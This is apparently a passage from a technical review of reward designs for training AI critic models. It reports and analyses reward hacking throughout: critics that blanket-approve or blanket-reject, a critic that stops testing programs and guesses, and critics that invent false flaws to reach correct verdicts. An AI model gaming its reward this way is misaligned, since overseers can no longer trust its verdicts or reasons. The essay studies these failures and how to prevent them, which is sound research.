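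*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* addresses the credit problem most directly. Its judge receives both the critique and the revision, and rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the critique and revision stayed faithful to the task. The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is used as the reward. A critic trained this way raised WritingBench scores by 2.78 points, compared with 2.11 for a critic rewarded only for better revisions and 1.90 for one rewarded only for the quality of its critiques. The generator gained 0.97 points unaided, so the first critic added about 1.6 times as much as the second.

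A second judge from another developer, Claude Opus 4.8, chose the same best critique for 89.5% of 200 tasks, so the rankings don't seem to depend much on which model judges. But both judges had to decide whether the weakness was real, and a reward based only on the revision was attractive because it avoided that question.

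## Does rewarding revisions also teach a critic to judge?

Xie and colleagues rewarded their critic only for revisions that passed the tests, but each critique also ended in a verdict on the first solution. They scored these verdicts with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising passing and failing solutions. Fine-tuning raised macro F1 from 61.19% to 68.55% because the model had seen the test results when it wrote the example critiques, so their verdicts contained information about which solutions worked. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded successful revisions, then raised macro F1 only to 69.10%, even though it increased the share of solved problems from 8.36% to 11.76%.

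That half point combines two opposite changes. According to the paper, reinforcement learning lowered F1 on passing solutions from 95.54% to 93.19% and raised it on failing ones from 41.26% to 45.02%. The two labels are probably swapped. Only 7.88% of first solutions pass, so unless the researchers tested the critic on a different mix of solutions, a critic that scored 95.54% on passing ones would also be almost perfect on failing ones. If the labels are swapped, the critic got better at recognising good solutions and slightly worse at recognising bad ones, which would fit the fall in the share of solutions that revision spoiled, from 3.03% to 0.85%.

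### Cautious and aggressive critics

Xi and colleagues tracked verdicts and revisions throughout training, using Qwen2.5-3B as both generator and critic on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They first fine-tuned the generator to follow critiques faithfully, then kept it fixed and trained the critic with three different rewards. Each row of the table is one possible outcome of a revision.

| First answer → revision | Final result | Improvement | Correction |
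|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first reward is b, which is 1 if the revision is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second is b − a, where a is the same score for the first answer. The third mostly rewards turning wrong answers into right ones.

The first two rewards produced a cautious critic. Its critiques led the generator to keep its answers, so the generator changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but corrected few additional wrong answers. The correction reward produced an aggressive critic, which led to more corrections but did little to stop the generator from changing right answers to wrong ones. With each reward, the critic became better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind.

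It is no surprise that the first two rewards had the same effect. The improvement reward looks stricter, since it penalises a critique that spoils a right answer. But the generator is fixed and writes its first answer before the critic writes anything, so the average of a doesn't depend on the critic's parameters θ:

∇E[b − a] = ∇E[b] − ∇E[a] = ∇E[b]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, the direction in which training moves the critic. The term also cancels when trainers compare several critiques of the same answer. Suppose three of four critiques keep a right answer right and the fourth makes it wrong. The final-result rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the improvement rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1. Subtracting each set's mean gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75 in both cases.

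The correction reward does change what the critic learns, because it gives right first answers only a fifth of the weight. (GRPO would cancel this weight when it divides by the standard deviation. Xi and colleagues based their method on RLOO, a similar algorithm without that division.)

### Why a good judge might still give bad verdicts

Xi and colleagues suggest that the critics judged poorly because rewards based on the generator's answers don't account for how well a critic judges. A simple calculation suggests that these rewards can also be higher for the wrong verdict, even when the critic judges well.

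Let p be the critic's estimate of the probability that an answer is right. Suppose that the generator keeps any answer the critic approves. If the critic objects, suppose that a right answer survives half the time and that the generator fixes a wrong one 30% of the time. The expected final-result rewards are then:

- approve: p
- object: 0.5p + 0.3(1 − p)

Objecting earns more only if p, the critic's probability that the answer is right, is below 0.375, whereas an honest critic would object whenever p is below 0.5. The critic therefore earns more by approving an answer that it gives a 60% chance of being wrong. With the correction reward, approving earns 0.2p and objecting earns 0.1p + 0.3(1 − p), which raises the threshold to 0.75. The critic then earns more by rejecting an answer that it gives a 70% chance of being right.

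The thresholds depend on the made-up figures, but they match the behavior of the cautious and aggressive critics in the experiment. They also depend on how the generator responds to objections. If it never changed a right answer after an objection, the critic would lose no reward by objecting to everything.

### Verdicts first, then revisions

The remedy that Xi and colleagues propose, Critique-RL, has two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the generator does next. A KL penalty keeps it close to the fine-tuned model it started from. The second stage brings in the revision:

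reward = b + β₁v

Here v is the verdict reward from the first stage and β₁ is its weight. The KL penalty now keeps the critic close to the model from the end of that stage, so that it doesn't get worse at judging while it learns to give better advice.

The weight of the verdict reward, β₁, is unclear. It is 0.2 in the main text but 0.9 in an appendix, after a comparison of values only from 0.88 to 0.92. In the calculation above, adding the verdict reward raises the threshold for objecting from 0.375 to 0.42 with the lower weight and to 0.46 with the higher one. Either weight would reduce the bias towards approval but not remove it.

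The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three sets of maths problems (MATH, GSM8K and AQuA). The two critics in the middle rows learned from revisions alone, using the algorithms of Retroformer and CTRL.

| Critic | Accuracy after revision (%) | Verdict accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 61.6 | – |
| Fine-tuned only | 63.4 | 71.9 |
| Revision reward, PPO | 65.5 | 71.9 |
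| Revision reward, GRPO | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Two stages | 70.6 | 84.6 |

The paper's headline gains for the two-stage critic, compared with using no critic, are 9.02 percentage points on these tests and 5.70 on two sets of problems from outside the training data. The two-stage critic's lead over the GRPO critic was smaller, at 3.9 points on the first group and 2.45 on the second.

On difficult problems, even the two-stage critic was too reluctant to reject answers. Xi and colleagues paired their 7-billion-parameter critics with a 72-billion-parameter generator on TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. The generator solved 21.4% of the problems, so a critic would have a verdict accuracy of 21.4% if it approved every answer and 78.6% if it rejected every answer. The PPO critic scored 21.4%, the GRPO critic 21.1% and the two-stage critic 46.6%. The two-stage critic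 must therefore have approved many wrong answers.

Better verdicts alone did little to improve revisions. With the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, stage one raised verdict accuracy from 66.5% to 78.7%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 44.2% to 45.9%. In one example, the stage-one critic correctly judged an answer wrong but gave poor advice, and the revision was wrong too. Stage two raised accuracy after revision to 48.6% and verdict accuracy to 82.8%.

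The researchers also gave GPT-4o the correct solutions and had it assess 600 critiques, all of which had turned a wrong answer into a right one. It judged 96.2% of the verdicts to be right and rated 93.3% of the critiques as high quality. The check did not cover critiques that failed or that objected to right answers.

### A separate reward for each outcome

*ReCrit* addresses a related problem by assigning a different reward to each of the four outcomes. It trains the model that answers scientific questions, not a critic. The model answers a question, receives a templated comment and answers again. The comment challenges the answer, asks the model to check it or expresses agreement, but never points out a flaw. The model therefore has to judge its own answer and can't rely on the comment's tone.

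| First answer → second answer | Name in the paper | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right → right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Right → wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |
| Wrong → wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |

The model gets 1.6 points more for keeping a right first answer than for making it wrong, and 1.1 points more for fixing a wrong first answer than for failing to fix it. These weights protect right answers more strongly than a plain reward for the final result, where both differences are 1. The correction reward that made Xi and colleagues' critic aggressive protects right answers less than the plain reward does, with differences of 0.2 and 1.

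The weights could also teach a model to answer wrongly at first, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right answers. *ReCrit* reduces this risk by giving most of the credit or blame to the second answer. The models showed no clear sign of having learned to fail at first. Averaged over tests in chemistry, biology and earth science, first-answer accuracy was 1.3 points lower than the untrained model's for Qwen3.5-4B and 1.3 points higher for Qwen3.5-9B.

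After the comment, the 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 45.4% for the untrained model. Without a separate model that reads the candidate answers and chooses a final one, accuracy was 53.0%, and the model fixed 8.1% of answers and spoiled 1.7%. Rewarding only the final answer made almost no difference, because the number of spoiled answers rose by almost as much as the number of corrections.

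*ReCrit* samples several first answers to the same question and compares their outcomes. If the reward depends only on the final result, a second answer can earn a high reward merely because the first was already right. Subtracting the first answer's score can remove some of this noise, although it made no difference for a critic with a fixed first answer. The results don't show whether the four weights would improve a critic, because the comments came from templates.

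### Does training need two stages?

A simpler option is to add the verdict and revision rewards from the start. Xi and colleagues in effect tested this when they trained their 3-billion-parameter critic without stage one.

| Training | MATH, after revision (%) | MATH, verdicts (%) | AQuA, after revision (%) | AQuA, verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision reward only (GRPO) | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.5 | 62.2 |
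| Stage one only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Weighted sum from the start | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Two stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| Two stages, improvement reward in the second | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |

On MATH, the two-stage critic's verdicts beat those of the critic trained on revisions alone by 13.5 points, and the weighted sum accounted for 10.4 of them. Keeping the verdict reward during stage two also mattered. Without it and the matching KL penalty, verdict accuracy on AQuA fell to 61.6%.

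The evidence for a separate first stage is weaker. The last row gives an idea of the noise, because replacing the final result with the improvement shouldn't change what the critic learns. Xi and colleagues attribute this row's lower scores to a poorer match between the reward and the test, but the derivation above rules that out. On AQuA, accuracy after revision fell by 2.8 points, or seven of 254 questions, both with the replacement and without stage one. On MATH, which is much larger, it fell by 1.0 point without stage one and by 0.4 with the replacement. The version without stage one probably also had half as many updates, since each stage lasted 500 steps.

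Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, tested stages again in October 2026, on web pages that have to meet a list of requirements. Their critic reads the requirements and the code, without seeing the page run, and says whether each requirement is met. A browser then tests the page, which provides a verdict reward:

D = share of failed requirements identified + share of satisfied requirements identified − 1

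If the critic catches three of four failures and approves five of six working features, D is 0.75 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.58. A critic that approves everything or rejects everything gets 0. The revision reward, H, is the average score of three revised pages minus the score of the original. Training uses D alone for the first 15 updates and H + 0.2D after that.

One Qwen3.5-9B model wrote the pages, the critiques and the revisions, and it learned all three tasks together. The table gives scores on two benchmarks before and after revision.

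| Critic's reward | WebRise, first page | WebRise, revised | WebGen-Bench, first page | WebGen-Bench, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 35.6 | 40.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Revision only | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
| Verdicts only | 36.9 | 40.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| Weighted sum from the start | 37.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 33.2 |
| Two stages | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

Two-stage training gave the best revised pages on both benchmarks, 2.0 and 5.7 points ahead of the weighted sum. Meng and colleagues conclude that the order of the rewards matters. But most of that lead (1.8 and 5.1 points) was already present in the first pages, before any critique. The schedule may therefore have improved the model's page-writing more than its critiques. Among the versions with a critic, training on the revision reward alone produced the largest gains from first to revised pages, 3.7 and 11.9 points, compared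 with 2.4 and 4.7 for two-stage training. However, its first pages were worse, which left more room for improvement.

There is still a plausible case for starting with verdicts. Meng and colleagues point out that the revision reward depends on how well the model can currently act on a critique, while the browser checks verdicts directly. The verdict reward is therefore probably more reliable early in training. To test whether starting with verdicts makes a better critic, researchers would need to keep the generator fixed and give both schedules the same number of updates.

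*ProCrit*, the sarcasm detector, adds together three rewards for its critic instead of introducing them in stages. They cover its verdicts (rating right answers highly and wrong ones poorly), useful revisions and correct formatting. On one benchmark, the full reward gave an F1 score of 83.1% after revision. The score fell to 82.2% without the verdict reward and 82.6% without the revision reward. Removing the formatting reward also lowered it, to 82.4%, so these differences are too small to show which reward matters most. The paper doesn't test a staged version.

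Any summed reward also gives partial credit. If a critic approves a wrong answer and the generator fixes it anyway, the critic still gets 1 of a possible 1.2 points when β₁ is 0.2. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) instead multiplies two checks to select critiques for training. A critique passes only if the revision is right and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. Reinforcement learning could use the same product as a reward, but more critiques would score zero, so there would be more groups in which every critique gets the same reward and the critic has nothing to learn from.

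## How are critics trained when their verdicts can be checked?

Critique-RL begins by rewarding the critic only for correct verdicts, and some pipelines use no other reward. A program runs the tests or compares the final answer with a known one, and the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the result and 0 if it doesn't. This takes less compute than a revision reward because no generator has to write a revision, and it avoids the noise the generator adds. But the text before the verdict doesn't affect the reward. In the running example, a critic that rejects `n_lists` because the inner lists are all the same list gets 1, and so does a critic that rejects it by wrongly claiming that it crashes when n is zero.

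The same kind of reward works better for models that solve maths problems. Wang and colleagues, who found many right preferences with flawed critiques, also tested models on 500 maths problems, where right answers with flawed reasoning were extremely rare. A model seldom reaches the right answer to a maths problem by accident, because there are many possible answers, while a verdict has only two.

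*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) treats this as noise in the reward. It generates several revisions from each critique, uses their results to estimate the critique's quality, and adds the estimate to the verdict reward. Qwen2.5-7B became better at both solving maths problems and critiquing solutions than it did with the verdict reward alone, but the method again requires compute to generate revisions.

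### Learning from test results

*SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trains a critic for coding agents. The critic reads a trajectory (the full record of an agent's attempt to fix a software issue) of up to 64,000 tokens, writes an analysis, and then judges whether the agent succeeded. Unit tests provide the true label.

The researchers fine-tuned the critic on 10,390 trajectories, or 8.7% of the training data. Each trajectory was paired with another attempt at the same issue, so that one attempt in each pair had succeeded and the other had failed. GPT-5.5 compared the two and explained why each had succeeded or failed, and the researchers adapted the explanations for a critic that sees only one trajectory. The other 91.3% of the data had test results but no explanations. The researchers used it for reinforcement learning, in which the critic received +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for anything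 else. The labels took little work to obtain, but this stage took about 533 hours on 128 chips, compared with 15 hours for fine-tuning.

The table shows results on 43,445 test trajectories, 66% of them successful. The last row is a simple calculation for comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Critic | Accuracy | Successes approved | Failures rejected | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
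| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 57 | 85 | 0.3 | 75 |
| After fine-tuning | 66 | 67 | 62 | 49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78 | 85 | 64 | 69 |
| Approving everything | 66 | 100 | 0 | – |

The untrained model rejected only 68 trajectories. Its accuracy was below 66% because many of its responses contained no readable verdict. After fine-tuning, the model could recognise both good and bad trajectories to some extent, but its overall accuracy was no better than if it had approved every trajectory.

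Reinforcement learning then added 12 points of accuracy, mostly by teaching the critic to approve more of the successful trajectories. The critic still approved 36% of the failed ones. On R2E-Gym, the smallest of the three sources in the test set, its accuracy was 62%, while a critic that approved every trajectory would have scored 68%.

Hu and Chong describe the evaluation as preliminary. They have not yet checked whether the critic's analyses are coherent and based on evidence, so it is unknown how often the critic identifies the real cause of a failure when it correctly rejects. They also plan to test reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage.

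### When guessing pays

For reinforcement learning, Hu and Chong used all the remaining failed trajectories and an equal number of successful ones. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without this balance. Its critic, Arbiter, reviews solutions to competitive programming problems and can write and run its own tests. Arbiter's training data contained 20,000 programs, 85% of which were faulty.

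In one experiment, researchers rewarded the critic only for its verdict. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%. The critic also investigated less. Its average number of tool uses fell from 4.9 per program to less than one, and the share of reviews without any tool use rose from 45% to over 70%.

A small calculation shows why this paid. Suppose a critic that tests programs carefully gets 80% of its verdicts right in both classes. Its average reward compares with that of a critic that rejects everything as follows:

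| Behaviour | 85% of programs faulty | 50% of programs faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test carefully | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reject everything | 0.85 | 0.50 |

On the unbalanced data, careful testing gets a higher reward than rejecting everything only if it is over 85% accurate. Before training, Arbiter's verdicts on a separate benchmark were 71% accurate, so rejecting everything was the easier way to raise the reward. Balancing the classes removes that advantage.

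Trainers could also keep the unbalanced data and give more reward for correct verdicts on the rarer class. But standard GRPO would cancel these weights, just as it would in CTRL. Balanced data avoids this problem. With either remedy, the critic still doesn't have to explain its verdict and may learn to guess from superficial features of the code.

### Paying for a counterexample

Deng and colleagues kept the unbalanced data and changed the reward for a rejection. Their critic, Arbiter, ends each review with a verdict, a written diagnosis and, if it finds a possible fault, a short program that generates one test input, a "witness" of the kind described earlier. Arbiter has no access to the official tests or a reference solution. A separate system checks that the input is valid under the problem's rules, then runs the program under review and a reference solution on it.

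A rejection of a faulty program can earn up to 1.00:

| What the critic gets right | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program is faulty | 0.05 |
| The input generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 |
| The type of failure, such as a wrong answer or a timeout | 0.05 |

Programs that don't compile are an exception, since they can't be run on any input. If a critic rejects all the programs that do compile but supplies no inputs, its reward on the faulty ones is now at most 0.10, so the old shortcut no longer works.

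The reward for approving a right program is 1.00, with no proof required. An input can prove that a program is faulty, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is right. The critic can therefore still guess when it approves. Suppose it has searched without success and gives the program a 30% chance of being right. Approving earns 0.30 on average, while rejecting with a harmless input earns at most 0.25 × 0.7, or about 0.18. (The researchers also tried a penalty for approving faulty programs, which reduced one kind of error and increased the other.)

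The trained critic nevertheless did not become too lenient. On the harder problems in USACO-Judge, a benchmark of 900 programs built for the project, it submitted a counterexample for 92% of the faulty programs, up from 70% before training. It also approved 67% of the correct programs, up from 61%, but still rejected a third of them.

A counterexample can show that the official verdict on a program is wrong. One program had passed all the official tests for a problem that asks for an array with given minimums and maximums. It used zero internally to mean "no minimum", but zero is also a legal minimum. Arbiter's counterexample was a test that required an array with one element and a minimum of zero. The program output that no such array existed, although [0] is a valid answer. A reward based only on the official verdict would count this discovery as a mistake, but the new reward adds 0.10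 for a valid counterexample to an officially accepted program.

After training, the critic broke 62.7% of the faulty programs across the project's two benchmarks, up from 40.6%. Its verdict accuracy on USACO-Judge rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, broke 81.5% of the faulty programs without tools.

The reward does not depend on whether the written diagnosis is correct, but it drops by 0.05 if the diagnosis exceeds 1,000 tokens. Three competitive programmers assessed 400 diagnoses and judged 83% correct. About half of those correct diagnoses were for correct programs, which had no bug to explain. Of the diagnoses that reported a bug, roughly 70% were correct. In 37 cases, Arbiter reported a bug in a program with full marks and had no valid counterexample.

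Counterexamples broke the program in 71.6% of cases with a correct diagnosis and 10.3% of cases with an incorrect or empty one. A successful counterexample is therefore a useful sign of a good diagnosis, but far from proof of every claim in the diagnosis. The audit included no diagnoses from before training, so it can't show whether the reward improved the diagnoses.

Arbiter's diagnoses were more useful for revision than its counterexamples, although training rewarded the counterexamples and not the diagnoses. A counterexample shows that something is wrong, but the generator still has to find the cause. Deng and colleagues gave two generators Arbiter's verdict along with either the diagnosis or the code that generates the counterexample. The diagnosis led to higher scores in ten of twelve comparisons. On the hardest problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 32.8 points with diagnoses and 26.3 with counterexamples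 when allowed one revision.

### Rewards for finding the first wrong step

Maths solutions consist of steps, so a critic can be trained to give a more specific verdict than right or wrong. After fine-tuning DeepCritic, Yang and colleagues rewarded it for answering with the number of the first wrong step, or with −1 if the whole solution is right. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. A ten-step solution has eleven possible answers, so the critic is less likely to be right by chance than with a plain yes or no. A critic that always answers −1 still earns the reward on every correct solution, so the mix of right and wrong solutions matters here too.

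The researchers trained one version of the critic on 40,700 solutions with human labels and another on 14,200 solutions that they labelled automatically. For the automatic labels, a model tried several times to finish each wrong solution from each of its steps. The researchers labelled a step as the first wrong one if every attempt from it and from all later steps failed, while more than half the attempts from each earlier step succeeded. They discarded wrong solutions in which no step met these criteria.

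The automatic labels raised the average F1 score to 63.5%. This gain was about 70% as large as the gain from the human labels, with about a third of the data. A reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 63.4% without any critic training, so part of what DeepCritic learned may be general reasoning.

The version trained on human labels also helped with revision. Its critiques raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH problems from 74.0% to 77.2%, while critiques from the untrained model lowered it to 72.2%. But Yang and colleagues did not test revisions with the fine-tuned critic, so it is unclear how much the step reward contributed.

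A critic can pick out the right step and still give a false reason for rejecting it. In DeepCritic's opening example, the task is to find four consecutive positive even numbers whose sum is a perfect square. If the smallest is x, the sum is 4x + 12 = y². One step in the solution is that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. DeepCritic rejects this as too strong and says that y only has to be even. But the step is correct, because x is even, so (y/2)² = x + 3 is odd, which makes y/2 odd and both y − 2 and y + 2 divisible by 4.

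The claim is true. Because x is even, 4x is divisible by 8, so y² leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8. That means y is twice an odd number, which makes y − 2 and y + 2 both multiples of 4. For example, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, so y is 6 and the two numbers are 4 and 8. The solution could have explained the step better, but DeepCritic's objection is false. The paper marks the step as wrong, so the critique would still earn the full reward.

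When Tang and colleagues evaluated SCRIT, they found that a critic can locate an error without understanding it. In a problem about handshakes, the critic picked the step that the human label marked as wrong but misunderstood the error, and its correction gave 22 instead of 12. They therefore gave credit for locating an error only if the critic's correction also led to a valid solution. Trainers could add the same condition to the reward.

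A critic can also learn to locate errors without step labels. Tang and colleagues trained RefCritic with rewards for correct verdicts and successful revisions. Its two versions averaged 68 and 77 on ProcessBench, compared with 66 for DeepCritic. However, RefCritic's models are twice as large as DeepCritic's and were first trained on critiques from a larger reasoning model. During reinforcement learning, their average critique grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for one version and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the other, which gave them more room to examine each step.

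*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) gives some evidence that the critic needs a direct reward for judging. It trains one model to solve problems and assess its own steps. After fine-tuning, the model approved 94.3% of right steps but caught only 31.1% of wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer and its format barely changed the share of wrong steps it caught. With an additional "critique-consistency" reward, the model caught 57.3% of them. It also labelled 23% of all steps as wrong instead of 11%, when 19% were actually wrong.

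### Reward models that write a critique first

Most everyday requests have no tests or step labels, but many datasets record which of two answers people preferred. CLoud, a reward model from 2024, learned from such preferences and from a stronger teacher's critiques to write a critique before giving a score. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, removed the need for a teacher with a method called Critic-RM:

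1. Llama 3.1 70B writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. The researchers keep a pair of answers only if the one people preferred has the higher average score.
3. The model either merges the critiques into summaries or rates them, in which case the researchers keep the best two.
4. The same model learns to write these critiques and to score an answer after reading its critique.

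The last step combines two training losses, which measure how far the model is from its targets:

loss = w × critique loss + (1 − w) × score loss

The weight w is 1 during the first pass through the data and falls to 0.1 during the second, so training ends with most of the weight on the score. The filter in step 2 is the main way people's preferences affect what the model learns to write. Xie and colleagues describe the critiques in both CLoud and Critic-RM as primarily a by-product of the score.

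The critiques raised scores on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models predict preferences. With the same base model and preference data, a standard reward model scored 86.4%, CLoud 87.6% and the better version of Critic-RM 90.5%. Yu and colleagues used CriticBench to test the critiques themselves. The second column of numbers shows how many answers were right after a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, corrected them using the critiques.

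| Critic | Verdicts, F1 (%) | Answers right after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 67.0 |
| CLoud | 81.9 | 69.6 |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 88.3 | 74.3 |
| Critic-RM, best-rated critiques | 87.9 | 73.9 |

Critic-RM's critiques thus became more useful for some tasks, even though the method aimed at better scores. With summarised critiques, accuracy after correction rose from 57.3% to 72.5% in maths but fell from 59.3% to 57.0% on common-sense questions, even though F1 for verdicts on those questions rose from 65.5% to 75.3%. The training data included pairs of maths solutions with known answers, which may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues did not test corrections written without a critique, so some of the improvement over the original answers may have come from making a second attempt rather than from the critiques.

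Many newer reward models are trained with reinforcement learning to write a critique of two answers and choose one. They get a reward if people chose the same answer. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies this reward by a score for the model's reasons, so a right choice gets no reward if none of the reasons match a human's. The score is average precision, which also depends on the order of the model's reasons. Suppose a person gave two reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match them. Precision is the share of the model's reasons so far that match, which is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second. The score is therefore (1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83.

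That method needs a human critique of every pair. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had human critiques for only 12,000 of their 60,000 pairs. They used these to train a helper model that lists the points a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each label, the quality of the critique is:

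q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three matched points, one missing and one incorrect, q is 6/9, or 0.67. The reward is 1 + λq for a right choice, where λ is the weight of the critique's quality, and 0 for a wrong one. If the choice is right, the reward is therefore still 1 even when q is 0. When every attempt in a group makes the wrong choice, the model revises one of them using the list of points, without being told which answer people preferred. A successful revision replaces the failed attempt, which gives the model something to learn from.

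When Li and colleagues removed the quality term, Gemma 3 12B's critiques became clearly worse, but its choices were almost as accurate. On HelpSteer3, accuracy fell only from 77.7% to 76.7%, while the share of correct choices with an unreliable critique rose from 17.1% to 25.8%. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones, so both rates of unreliable critiques may be somewhat too high.

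## What stops a critic from reaching the right verdict by inventing flaws?

A small proof shows how a reward for correct verdicts can pay a critic for bad reasons. Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and the proof only works out that n = 1, 2 and 3 give 2, 6 and 12. Three examples don't prove a general claim, so an expert gives the proof 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. A critic also gives it 0, but on the grounds that 3² + 3 is 13, which is false. If the reward is

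verdict reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

the critic gets 1 − |0 − 0| = 1, the maximum.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a critic of proofs with this reward and pointed out that the critic could reach the right verdict by inventing flaws. To address this, they added meta-verification, a second check of whether the flaws a critique names exist and justify its verdict.

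### Scoring the critique as well as the verdict

The critic, which the paper calls a verifier, reads a problem and a proof without a reference solution. Its training had five steps:

1. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs of contest problems. A rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.
2. The critic learned through reinforcement learning to list a proof's flaws and predict its score, using the verdict reward above.
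3. Experts scored the critic's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1.
4. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those scores from the problem, the proof and the analysis.
5. Training of the critic continued with a new reward, the verdict reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score. (A third factor is 0 if the response lacks the required format.)

An analysis gets a meta-verification score of 0 if every flaw it claims is unfounded, and 0.5 if only some are. If all the claimed flaws are real, or it claims none, it gets 1. The score drops to 0.5 if such an analysis has some other fault, such as a verdict that doesn't fit the flaws it found. For the proof about n² + n, the new reward works out as follows, assuming the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

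| What the critic writes | Its score for the proof | Verdict reward | Meta-verification | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples don't prove the general claim | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3² + 3 is 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No flaws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows from the rubric, which requires the meta-verifier to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only the verdict reward penalises missed flaws. A critic that approves a proof deserving 0.5 still gets 0.5, while one that gives the right score but invents its only flaw gets 0. If the critic has less than an even chance of correctly naming the minor error in such a proof, it gets more reward on average by approving the proof.

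On proofs held out from training, the average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic predicted proof scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier assigned the quality scores, so a critic that had learned to invent flaws that the meta-verifier accepts as real would produce the same rise. Shao and colleagues don't report expert scores for the analyses before and after, or how often the meta-verifier agrees with experts.

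The average also includes analyses that claim no flaws, which usually get full marks. If half the analyses were of this kind and all scored 1, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92. So invented flaws may have been more common at the start than the average of 0.85 suggests.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the method to a model that critiques images. It compares written explanations with boxes drawn around the supposed fault, and reports that boxes worked substantially better when the verdict and the rationale had separate training objectives. This may be because a box leaves less to interpret, though a box can't mark most flaws in a proof or an argument.

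### Comparing claimed flaws with an expert's

A meta-verifier can check a critique more easily if it is given the errors in the answer. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts read university-level proofs from beginning to end and recorded the first fatal error, any minor errors before it, and an explanation. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then compares a critique with these notes. A claimed flaw counts only if it matches an error in the notes, at the same step and for materially the same reason.

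One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. It derives a condition that any shortest curve must meet, shows that only circles meet it, and concludes that the circle is the shortest. The expert marked the conclusion as a fatal error because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The expert also noted a harmless sign convention error in an earlier step. A critic that rejects the proof only because of the sign error reaches the right verdict and identifies a real flaw, but misses the reason the proof fails.

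The same comparison provides a reward for training critics:

| Critique | Reward |
|---|---|
| Approves a correct proof, or names every relevant error and makes no significant false claim | 1 |
| Finds the fatal error but misses minor ones or adds a few false claims | 0.75 |
| Rejects a flawed proof for weak or wrong reasons | 0.5 |
| Gives the wrong verdict | 0 |

The complaint about the sign and a rejection based entirely on an invented flaw would both get 0.5. This reduces the incentive to invent flaws but doesn't remove it. Suppose a critic writes four critiques of a flawed proof, of which two approve it, one rejects it for an invented reason and one finds the real error. The rewards are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. GRPO gives the critique with the invented flaw an advantage of +0.30, so training makes it more probable. If the proof deserves 0, multiplying the scores as Shao and colleagues do would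 give rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and that critique's advantage would be −0.58.

Kong and colleagues tested eleven models as critics. The models' scores on flawed proofs fell by an average of 12.3 points when their reasons counted as well as their verdicts. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of these proofs but scored only 55.1 with reasons included, an average of about 0.75 per correct rejection. A correct rejection with a wrong reason still scores 0.5, so anywhere from none to about half of the model's correct rejections could have been badly reasoned.

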